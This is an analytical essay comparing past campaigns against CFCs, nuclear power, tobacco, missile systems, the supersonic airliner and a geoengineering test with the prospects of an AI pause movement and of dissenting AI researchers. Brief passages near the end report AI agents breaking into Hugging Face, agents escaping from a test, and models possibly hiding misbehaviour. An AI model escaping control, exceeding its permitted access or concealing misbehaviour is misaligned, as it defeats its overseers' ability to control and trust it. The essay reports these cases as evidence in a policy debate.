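DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had published findings in 1980 on alternatives that would work for some uses but not all, according to its *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986). *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, alleges that the company suspended its research once Reagan took office because it no longer expected regulation. This is plausible, since a more expensive substitute has little market while the original is legal.

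In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. The next year DuPont endorsed international limits, but not rules that applied only in the United States, which would have helped foreign competitors. It told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation." That September, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFC production by half. In March 1988, after a scientific panel found ozone losses over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Its main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators still needed at least five years of safety tests (Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

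*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes DuPont's change of position to its economic interests, the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and a worldwide limit would create a market for new chemicals that few companies could make. Campaigners helped create the threat of regulation, but the prospect of selling replacements gave DuPont a reason to support a treaty rather than just accept one. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production completely, and rich countries had largely done so by 1996, 22 years after the original calculation.

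### Nuclear power in Germany and the United States

Opposition to nuclear power in West Germany became a national movement in 1975, when residents and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl. The utility never built it. The Green Party, which grew partly out of such protests, entered the national parliament in 1983, and in 1998 it joined a coalition government that agreed to phase out nuclear power slowly. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives instead, which would have brought energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits.

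After the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant on March 11, 2011, huge crowds protested in Germany. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes. Later that month the Greens won the state of Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed for almost six decades. By the end of June, parliament had voted overwhelmingly to close every reactor by 2022. Energy companies sued, and the government eventually agreed to pay about €2.4 billion in compensation. The last reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices.

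Germany replaced nuclear power with coal, gas, imports and a lot of wind and solar. Some of these cost more or polluted more, but the country still had enough electricity. Merkel made her decision in under four months, but it depended on a party and a protest movement that had been growing for more than 30 years.

The United States never ordered a phase-out of nuclear power. Utilities canceled many planned reactors in the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 led federal regulators to tighten their rules, which raised costs further. One new rule required plans for evacuating people near a reactor. On Long Island, Suffolk County concluded that its residents could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in a plan for the Shoreham plant. The utility finished the reactor for about $6 billion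 but never ran it commercially.

US states also found a way to restrict nuclear power on their own. In 1976, California banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but the US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because California had defended it on economic grounds.

Protest probably contributed less to the American decline in nuclear power than to Germany's phase-out, because so much of the American decline came from costs. The United States also restrained the industry less completely than Germany did, with two new reactors opening in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

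### Tobacco

Tobacco is the most discouraging case for campaigners, because the evidence was strong decades before governments did much. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In 1954 American cigarette companies published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with health officials, then spent decades funding research and publicity meant to make the link seem unsettled. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress responded by requiring a mild warning label, and its ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio took effect only in 1971.

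The campaign did better when it focused on nonsmokers. Smokers could claim a right to risk their own health, but their coworkers had not agreed to breathe the smoke. From the early 1970s, local groups demanded smoke-free places, and in 1975 Minnesota passed a broad law requiring nonsmoking areas. In 1981 a large Japanese study found that nonsmoking wives of heavy smokers had more lung cancer than other nonsmoking wives.

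City councils passed much of the early American tobacco legislation, since the industry's lobbyists had less influence in cities than in state capitals. Tobacco companies responded by persuading many state legislatures to forbid stricter local rules. Leading the Future hopes Congress will override state AI laws in the same way.

The tobacco industry stayed united until 1996, when Liggett, the smallest of the major American cigarette makers, settled lawsuits with several states and later handed over internal documents. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their marketing. Ireland in 2004 became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs. Nicotine gum had been on sale for years by then, but it never replaced cigarettes for most smokers.

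The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 11 percent in the early 2020s. This was a major success for public health, but cigarettes are still legal. The decline took almost 60 years, and an AI pause campaign that took as long would not succeed until the early 2080s.

### How much difference protest made

Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates how much protest raised the probability of several outcomes. It gives no estimate for tobacco or for the decline of nuclear power in the United States.

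| Outcome | Added by protest, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Stronger British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| European halt on modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| German nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National CFC bans, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international CFC rules, from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are the judgments of one person, Harrison, who disclosed having taken part in AI protests. Harrison spent two to four hours researching most of the cases and invited experts to correct mistakes. The article does contain some mistakes. For example, it lists Italy among countries that never introduced nuclear power, but Italy ran reactors for more than two decades before voting against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. The figure for modified crops deserves the most weight because Harrison had studied that campaign in depth.

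Harrison's original calculation also overstated the effect of protest. It subtracted the probability of an outcome without protest from 100 percent, as if protest had made the outcome certain. If a ban had a 40 percent chance without protest and an 80 percent chance with it, protest added 40 percentage points, but the original formula gives 60. Harrison corrected the definition after a commenter, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out the error.

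Harrison also looked for cases where protest might have helped restrain a technology, so the list cannot show how often such campaigns fail. Genetically modified crops in the United States are a useful comparison, because the companies and products were much the same as in Europe. American activists got modified potatoes off the market by pressing restaurant chains and other food buyers, but by 2006 almost 90 percent of the American soy crop was modified, according to Mohorčich.

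Mikhail Samin made the main objection to using these cases as models for AI. Samin argued that none of the industries could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers did not see any of the technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness. Samin thought AI was "more like railroads," and that getting governments to treat it like CFCs would take a clear scientific consensus about the danger.

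Harrison replied that companies don't necessarily spend as much as they could. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Harrison doubted that companies were spending more than that on AI policy. German energy companies had tens of billions of euros at stake and still lost the political fight. Governments had also given up things they considered strategic. Sweden abandoned a nuclear weapons program that some of its politicians thought vital to national security. Harrison granted that AI might be more strategically important than any of these.

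Samin's point about money has become stronger since that exchange, because in 2026 alone the three largest spenders plan to invest several times the €73 billion at stake in Germany. But spending did not decide the European crop dispute. Monsanto spent $5 million on an advertising campaign in Europe and still could not get supermarkets to stock its products again. The point about strategic standing is harder to answer, because no rival could gain a decisive advantage over Germany by running reactors.

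### Which of these advantages AI campaigns have

Substitutes made restraint easier. Supermarkets could buy ordinary soya, and aerosol makers could use other propellants. Disputes over AI show the same pattern. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 campaigns and legal challenges and highlights four that succeeded within a year, including British students' protest against an algorithm that graded their exams. In each, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular institution, and the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt. The 2023 letter calling for an AI pause had none of these advantages, since the harms it warned of lay in the future and its demand threatened the industry's whole commercial direction.

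If AI development halted, users could keep using today's models, but the companies would have nothing new to sell in place of stronger ones, whereas DuPont had a new refrigerant. Even executives who fear the technology therefore have little financial reason to support a halt.

The AI industry has divided earlier than the tobacco industry did. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) show how such divisions affected six German drug companies during protests against genetic engineering in the 1980s. The protests weakened the managers who favored the technology, set company leaders against one another and made investment look riskier. Hoechst left a $37 million plant idle. All this happened before any national law on biotechnology took effect, and the 1990 law then permitted many of the practices that activists opposed.

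Employees at AI companies signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, which suggests that these companies are similarly divided. But Hoechst and Bayer also moved some of their biotechnology production abroad. Their rivals Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim succeeded with the technology, so dividing one company may simply shift its work to another.

Campaigners could put pressure on companies in AI's supply chain, but the public can't reach these companies as easily as it could reach supermarkets. The makers of advanced chips, for example, don't sell them to shoppers. Large business customers are more like supermarkets, because they buy from AI developers and sell to the public. They can refuse the models on sale today, but pause campaigners want to stop models that nobody has built yet. Business customers would have to refuse all of a developer's products until it agreed to stop training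 stronger models, which would cost them far more than changing soya suppliers cost the supermarket Iceland. Local governments may have more influence. Suffolk County stopped a finished reactor by refusing to cooperate, and towns that refuse data centers can at least make expansion slower and more expensive.

Support from a trusted body of scientists helped the campaigns against CFCs and tobacco, but it was not essential. Europe's campaign against genetically modified crops succeeded even though government advisers defended the technology and most scientists who study the crops consider approved varieties safe to eat. AI campaigners have prominent scientists on their side, but nothing yet with the authority of the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking.

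All these campaigns also had a government willing to act before others did. The United States banned most CFC aerosols a decade before the Montreal Protocol, Austria and Luxembourg banned a genetically modified corn in 1997 that the EU had approved, and Ireland banned smoking in pubs without waiting for other countries to do the same. Each government could expect to protect its own people. Harrison cites an estimate that following the Montreal Protocol alone would bring the United States about $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoiding skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion.

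By early December 2026, no government had ordered a pause on frontier AI. Austria could keep a crop out of its own fields, but banning frontier training would make it almost no safer, because none takes place there. Only the United States or China could achieve much by acting alone, and the protection would last only until developers elsewhere caught up.

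## Can people be mobilized against a technology that does not exist yet?

People have mobilized against technologies that nobody had deployed, and several times they won. In most of those cases, opponents could point to a building site, a budget request or a small-scale trial. Campaigners for an AI pause have few equivalents to point to for superintelligence. The movement against the bomb began after Hiroshima, but pause campaigners have to describe the danger of a system that nobody has built.

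An anticipatory movement opposes a technology before anyone deploys it. Much anti-nuclear campaigning was anticipatory. People knew from Hiroshima what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but many later campaigns opposed particular systems that were still plans or prototypes.

### Antiballistic missiles in the suburbs

In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-tipped missiles meant to shoot down incoming Chinese ones. At first, mostly specialists argued over it. In June 1968 the Senate voted 72 to 12 against cutting $227.3 million in funding for Sentinel, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 470* (1968).

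Then the Army began choosing sites, and ten of the fifteen planned locations were major cities (Spinardi 2010, *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*). In Westchester, a suburb of Chicago, a physicist from Argonne National Laboratory learned of the plan and told the press, according to Selk's *Sentinel in the Backyard* (1969). Critics warned that an enemy would aim at the bases, making nearby cities "megaton magnets," and that a warhead might explode by accident. Marchers shouted "No bombs in the backyard!" (Time, *Shelving the Safeguard*).

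Work had already started on an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) site outside Boston when the Army held a public meeting in Reading on January 29, 1969. More than 1,000 people came through a blizzard, and many heckled the general who spoke. *Sharpner's Pond Sentinel ABM Site* credits the meeting with helping to recruit Senator Edward Kennedy to the opposition. Kennedy wrote to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird two days later. On February 6 Laird halted the program for a review. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, later said the halt was meant "to pull the teeth of public criticism."

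The two construction contracts near Boston were worth only about $3 million, but the whole program was much larger. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Sentinel-Safeguard* (1973) records that $861.4 million of Sentinel's money went to its successor, Safeguard, which President Richard Nixon announced that March. Safeguard used nearly the same equipment, but its first sites would protect missile fields in Montana and North Dakota.

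Moving the sites removed the suburban protesters' main grievance, but by then they had drawn in senators and prominent scientists. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew's casting vote saved it. The 1968 and 1969 votes were on different proposals, but opposition had clearly grown a great deal in 14 months.

A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union then limited each country to two sites, and the United States finished only one. Congress voted to close it almost as soon as the Army declared it operational in 1975. By then the system had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. Protest was only part of the reason. Spinardi found that the Army and the main contractor had privately doubted the system for years. One Army analysis estimated that the first two sites would save only 20 American missiles from an all-out Soviet attack.

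### A warhead in the budget

The neutron bomb was a small nuclear warhead that produced more radiation and less blast than an ordinary one. NATO planners wanted it to kill Soviet tank crews without flattening the West German towns around them. According to *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (van Dijk 2015), American officials had discussed it with their allies as many as four times without much reaction. In June 1977 the journalist Walter Pincus found its funding in a federal budget and described it in the *Washington Post* as a weapon designed to kill people rather than destroy buildings.

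Opponents had that description to point to, but no site or finished weapon. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called the bomb "a symbol of the perversion of thought." In the Netherlands, the Communist Party, which had just lost five of its seven seats in the lower house, organized a petition that gathered 1.2 million signatures, about one for every 12 inhabitants. The Soviet Union and East Germany helped the campaign, but the CIA and Dutch intelligence acknowledged that the public opposition was genuine. The Dutch defense minister resigned over the weapon in March 1978.

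President Jimmy Carter had to decide whether to produce the neutron bomb. Production had not begun, so stopping would cost little money. Carter wanted European governments to agree in advance to accept the warheads, and West Germany refused to be the only host. On April 7, 1978, Carter deferred production but left open the option of adding the neutron components later, according to his *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (1978). President Ronald Reagan ordered production in 1981 but kept the weapons in storage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*.

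Van Dijk considers public aversion to the bomb more decisive than the Dutch government's reluctance. Viola's *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (2015) disputes that European resistance explains the deferral, and argues that Carter thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because protest was one source of those political disadvantages.

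### An airliner that had never flown

The US government began funding a supersonic airliner in 1963. By 1971 it had spent nearly $1 billion, and no prototype had flown. But people already knew what supersonic flight sounded like. A plane flying faster than sound creates a shock wave along its whole route, which people on the ground hear as a boom across a strip tens of miles wide.

In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration tested public tolerance of sonic booms by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight a day for five months. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) reports that more than 15,000 people complained and almost 5,000 filed claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster. At the end of the tests, 73 percent of residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds of pressure per square foot, while Boeing's final design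 for a supersonic airliner would have produced about 2 when cruising and 3.5 when accelerating.

William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts, co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in his spare time. He drew "bang zone" maps of the areas that regular flights would affect, and newspapers reprinted them widely. Readers could look up their own town, so the maps made the airliner a local issue, as the choice of suburban sites had done for Sentinel. Later, opponents gave every senator maps showing how much of seven metropolitan areas the engine noise would reach.

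Congress had to fund the project, and two powerful senators from Washington State, Boeing's home, had protected it for years. An aide to one of them later said that trading votes works only while an issue is obscure. The project was no longer obscure by December 1970, when the Senate rejected its funding by 52 votes to 41. The Senate refused to restore the money the following March, by 51 to 46, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23* (1971). According to HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of Washington State history, the cancellation went ahead despite 122 airline orders and led to 7,500 layoffs.

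In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman calls the booms the key to the opponents' victory. Primack and von Hippel agree that noise first drew national attention, but think Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. Both explanations are plausible, because the booms turned a routine budget item into a national dispute, and the plane's poor economics then gave undecided senators a respectable reason to vote against it.

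### A balloon test with nothing to release

SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, was a Harvard project to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The researchers planned to release at most about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon. In 2021 they wanted to test the balloon and its equipment over northern Sweden without releasing any dust.

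The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and several Swedish environmental groups demanded that Harvard cancel the project. The test flight itself posed almost no danger, but they objected that the research would weaken efforts to cut emissions and that the technology could have catastrophic consequences if anyone used it on a large scale. Within weeks, an advisory committee at Harvard recommended postponing the flight, and the university ended the project in 2024.

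The campaign against SCoPEx is the closest of these cases to a campaign against superintelligence, because opponents stopped a harmless early step by arguing about where it might lead. But SCoPEx was also the easiest target. Press reports put the budget of Harvard's wider research program at about $20 million, nobody's income depended on the results, and Harvard had a reputation to protect. A small American company, Make Sunsets, has since released tiny amounts of reflective particles from balloons anyway, and sells "cooling credits" to pay for it. If AI follows the same pattern, frontier research was easiest to stop in the early 2010s, when universities still did much of it.

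### The missiles that arrived

In 1979, NATO planned to deploy 572 new American missiles in Western Europe. ADST, which gathers American diplomats' recollections, concludes that the neutron bomb fiasco had made the Carter administration more determined to go ahead. The earlier victory over the neutron bomb also encouraged the protesters.

Opponents of the American nuclear missiles planned for Western Europe knew the type of weapon, many of the bases and the planned date years in advance. Women set up a protest camp outside one base, Greenham Common in England, in 1981. In October 1983, well over a million people marched in Western European cities. But the decision lay with the host governments, and earlier that year voters in Britain and West Germany had reelected leaders who supported the missiles. The first missiles arrived that November. By then the United States had committed billions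 of dollars to them.

Protest had some effect even here, as the Dutch government kept postponing its share of the missiles, and none had arrived when a 1987 treaty abolished the whole class. Elsewhere, governments had promised one another to go ahead, which made them much harder to move than Carter had been in 1978, when each ally was waiting for another to take responsibility. Enormous crowds can turn out against a deployment with a known date and place, but governments may still decide that backing down would do them more harm than the protests.

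### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge set out the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. Once they know the effects, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city in 1900, for example, could have planned streets and housing to limit car traffic, but few people foresaw the need. By the time smog and congestion were obvious, millions of people could not get to work without driving.

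Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised governments to choose technologies that would be easy to correct if they turned out badly, and to keep their options open.

Opponents of Sentinel and the airliner largely escaped the first half of the dilemma. They knew a good deal about the effects in advance because the government had already exploded nuclear warheads and flown supersonic military planes. They also escaped much of the second half. Spinardi asks why heavy spending on Safeguard did not lock the country into keeping it. A large government project depends mostly on officials' continued commitment, so it can collapse when that commitment ends. Consumer technologies become harder to abandon as users learn skills and other businesses grow up to support them, as gas stations support gasoline cars.

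AI is harder to mobilize against on both counts. The products already on sale have users and surrounding businesses, which Safeguard lacked, and the effects of superintelligence are much less certain than those of a sonic boom. However, future models do not have users yet. Once released, each model gains users who would miss it, so campaigners have a reason to act before it goes on sale.

### No date to march against

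A frontier AI company may release several models in a year, each somewhat better than the last, and no developer is likely to announce the day it will switch on a superintelligent system. Opponents of any one release have to explain why that model should be stopped when people are already using its predecessor.

The older campaigns could also win by persuading Congress to refuse the new money that Sentinel and the airliner needed. AI companies raise their own money, so development continues if Congress does nothing. A law requiring approval before each large training run would give campaigners regular decisions to contest, but they would first have to get it passed.

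Data centers provide a place to protest but are a poor substitute for the Sentinel sites. A Sentinel base would have held the weapon itself, so the neighbors' fears led directly to the question of whether the country should have that weapon. Most neighbors of a data center worry about power bills and noise. The example of the physicist in Westchester suggests that local campaigns could change this, but they would need experts who can explain what the models trained in such a building might do.

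Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the belief that very advanced AI is coming may cause serious social conflict before any such system exists. He compares this to a bank run, in which depositors' fear can ruin a sound bank. He considers today's protests too small to halt the spread of AI but thinks they could grow. His argument is reasonable, but some of his main historical examples do not test it. For example, the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, attacked machines that employers were already using.

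Current models, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, are the closest AI equivalent to the Oklahoma City test. Engineers could calculate how much louder a heavier plane's boom would be, but nobody has a comparable formula for AI. A more capable model might misbehave more, behave better because of improved training, or hide its misbehavior. The break-in is good evidence that developers can lose control of agents, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligent system would do. Even in Oklahoma City, the results did not settle the argument, and the FAA stayed optimistic that people would come to accept the booms.

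Forecasts offer only unreliable dates. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Taken together, the researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year earlier. Asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they gave even odds for 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests the dates were very rough guesses.

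Many forecasts have since moved to much nearer dates. In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned about a swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months. Near dates help campaigns recruit, because people can easily put off acting on a danger expected in 2047. They also mean the public will soon see whether the warnings come true.

### The cost of a false alarm

Sceptics think this is where an anticipatory campaign is weakest. Most people cannot judge for themselves whether a future system would be dangerous, so they have to trust whoever warns them. If the disaster does not come when they expect it, they trust the next warning less, even if it is better founded. Others who warn about AI may lose credibility too, including those who never predicted a catastrophe.

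Critics have used past warnings that were not borne out to argue against later ones. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and opponents of environmental regulation have cited the failed prediction ever since. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have brought up the episode in later arguments about AI risk.

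Opponents of the supersonic airliner faced the same charge. Senator Barry Goldwater accused scientists of lending their names to "far-fetched and hypothetical possibilities." One of their warnings was shaky. Russell Train, chairman of the government's Council on Environmental Quality, told Congress in 1970 that water vapor from a fleet of the planes could destroy some of the ozone layer. By 1974 researchers thought that water vapor was probably less important than Train had suggested, but that nitrogen oxides from the engines might be much worse. The error did the campaign little harm, because opponents also objected to the planes' noise and cost, which people could check.

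Preventing a disaster can also damage the credibility of the people who warned about it. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that might have failed on January 1, 2000. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real. If a pause prevented a catastrophe, campaigners would have similar trouble proving that it had.

The sceptics' argument is strong against predictions with dates, but weaker against a campaign that says only that the risk is too high to accept. A person can reasonably object to a one-in-ten chance of disaster, even though nine times out of ten the disaster will not happen. But the public may not distinguish a warning about risk from a prediction. Laiba Rehman of PauseAI UK, for example, thinks extinction could come within two years. If it does not, few people will remember that she said only that it could.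 Campaigners risk less when they also make claims that outsiders can verify now, such as that a company's agents escaped from a test.

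## Do dissenting AI researchers carry the weight the atomic scientists did?

Dissenting AI researchers do not yet carry as much weight as the atomic scientists did. The AI researchers can speak far more freely, and one resignation post in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views within about a day. But the atomic scientists had already built the weapon they warned about, while AI dissenters are warning about systems that nobody has built. Some of the atomic scientists also advised presidents. Many of the AI dissenters' colleagues are less worried than they are, and most insiders who have spoken up do not ask for a pause.

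### Ignored in 1945, heard in 1946

The first scientific dissent over the bomb was secret. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the War Department a report. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. They also predicted that a surprise attack would set off an arms race, because other countries could soon work out the physics. Four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

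In July, Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Harry Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition went through Army channels and almost certainly never reached Truman. Neither document changed how the United States used the bomb.

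The signers did not speak for all their colleagues either. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that month, 46 percent preferred a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 15 percent preferred whatever use was most effective militarily.

After Hiroshima, people wanted to hear from the scientists. In October 1945, the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers help run atomic energy and allowed prison terms of up to ten years for scientists who broke secrecy rules. Scientists from the Manhattan Project laboratories went to Washington to fight it, and their local groups joined to form the Federation of American Scientists. According to Meyer, the chemist Harold Urey appealed for public engagement in the journal *Science* that November. In 1946 Albert Einstein explained the aim of a new committee of scientists: "To the village square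 we must carry the facts of atomic energy."

Senator Brien McMahon offered a rival bill, and in August 1946 Truman signed a version that gave control to the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian body. This was the scientists' clearest early success. It helped that Congress had to pass some law and that the scientists had a specific bill to support. But the commission went on to build thousands of weapons, and the law kept strict secrecy rules.

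### Petitions and presidential advisers

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Einstein had signed a few days before his death. Its 11 signers, nearly all of them Nobel laureates, urged governments to recognize that a world war could not serve their purposes. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs began discussing arms control in 1957.

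That May, the chemist Linus Pauling launched an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters that scientists were straying outside their own fields and that the campaign looked "almost like an organized affair." In January 1958, Pauling gave the United Nations 9,235 signatures from scientists in dozens of countries, and the total later passed 11,000.

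Eisenhower was more receptive to scientists he had chosen. Until late 1957 he had heard mostly from opponents of a test ban, such as Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, Eisenhower appointed a full-time science adviser, James Killian, and brought a science advisory committee into the White House. The physicist Hans Bethe led a study of whether the United States could detect secret Soviet tests. In April 1958 the committee advised Eisenhower that a test ban would benefit the country, and technical talks followed in Geneva that summer. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, also favored a ban.

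The advisers probably had a more direct effect than Pauling on the decision to negotiate, because they could tell the president what instruments would detect. But the petition and public alarm about fallout gave Eisenhower a reason to ask them. Wittner names Pauling, Russell and Einstein among the prominent people who attacked the arms race as public opinion turned against testing.

### Teller and the Oppenheimer hearing

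Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, led the scientific opposition to a test ban. In June 1957, Teller and two colleagues told Eisenhower that a few more years of testing would let them build bombs with almost no fallout. The next year Teller and Albert Latter wrote that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. Pauling thought the fallout would cause many thousands of birth defects and cancers. Teller and Pauling largely agreed on how much radiation the tests released, but nobody had good data on whether such small doses did harm.

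In August 1963, Teller urged the Senate to reject the treaty, but the Senate approved it by a wide margin. Kennedy had distinguished scientists on his side, and his promise to continue underground testing addressed part of Teller's objection.

Oppenheimer's case showed that the government could punish a scientist for dissent. In October 1949 a committee he chaired advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on the bomb three months later. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing his past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At a hearing the following spring, Teller testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands. The commission voted 4 to 1 to revoke the clearance, a day before it would have expired. In 2022 the US government declared the process flawed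 and voided the decision.

The hearing was a warning to every physicist who needed a clearance to work. Some still spoke out, and the Russell-Einstein Manifesto appeared a year later, but public dissent was left largely to people with jobs outside the weapons program. They faced reprisals too. The State Department had refused Pauling a passport in 1952, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that he name the people who had helped collect signatures, which he refused to do.

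### From Hinton to Coxon

The most eminent AI dissenters are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They developed many of the techniques behind modern AI and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers and won a Nobel Prize in physics the next year. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. LeCun has long dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity.

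The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it in May 2023, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By contrast, the general who ran the Manhattan Project never signed Szilard's petition. The AI researchers' employers also endorsed their warning, which gave it publicity but made it easier to distrust.

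In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of those companies published a letter accusing the companies of using broad confidentiality agreements to stop staff from voicing concerns, The Hill reported. Six of the thirteen stayed anonymous.

Jacob Coxon had a much larger audience. On September 8, 2026, the 27-year-old researcher announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and that he thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

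The post was harder to dismiss because colleagues who had not resigned agreed with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

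Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Their ideas included a special session, a new AI committee and a mandatory "kill switch." The leaders who controlled the agenda showed little urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them.

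The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post with uniting Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let regulators block catastrophically dangerous models. That is doubtful, because the article appeared four days after the post and senators seldom negotiate a bill that fast. The post more likely drew attention to work already under way.

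New York City gave the dissenters a formal platform. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the city council's speaker had asked Coxon to testify on October 5 and that two other former researchers were expected. The council threatened three AI companies with subpoenas and served one on a fourth, whereas in 1960 the dissenter, Pauling, was subpoenaed. Council members were also considering a bill to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay.

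### How many insiders want to stop?

The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" shows how far concern has spread among people who build AI. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, and Willison counted 1,324 names soon afterward. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate of each company's share, based on LinkedIn staff counts:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
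| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares understate support among researchers, since the staff counts include salespeople and lawyers, and many of the signers were senior. But as Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the statement did not call on anyone to slow down yet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, a kind of help Szilard could not have expected from the Army.

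The signers disagreed about what should come next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed any stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

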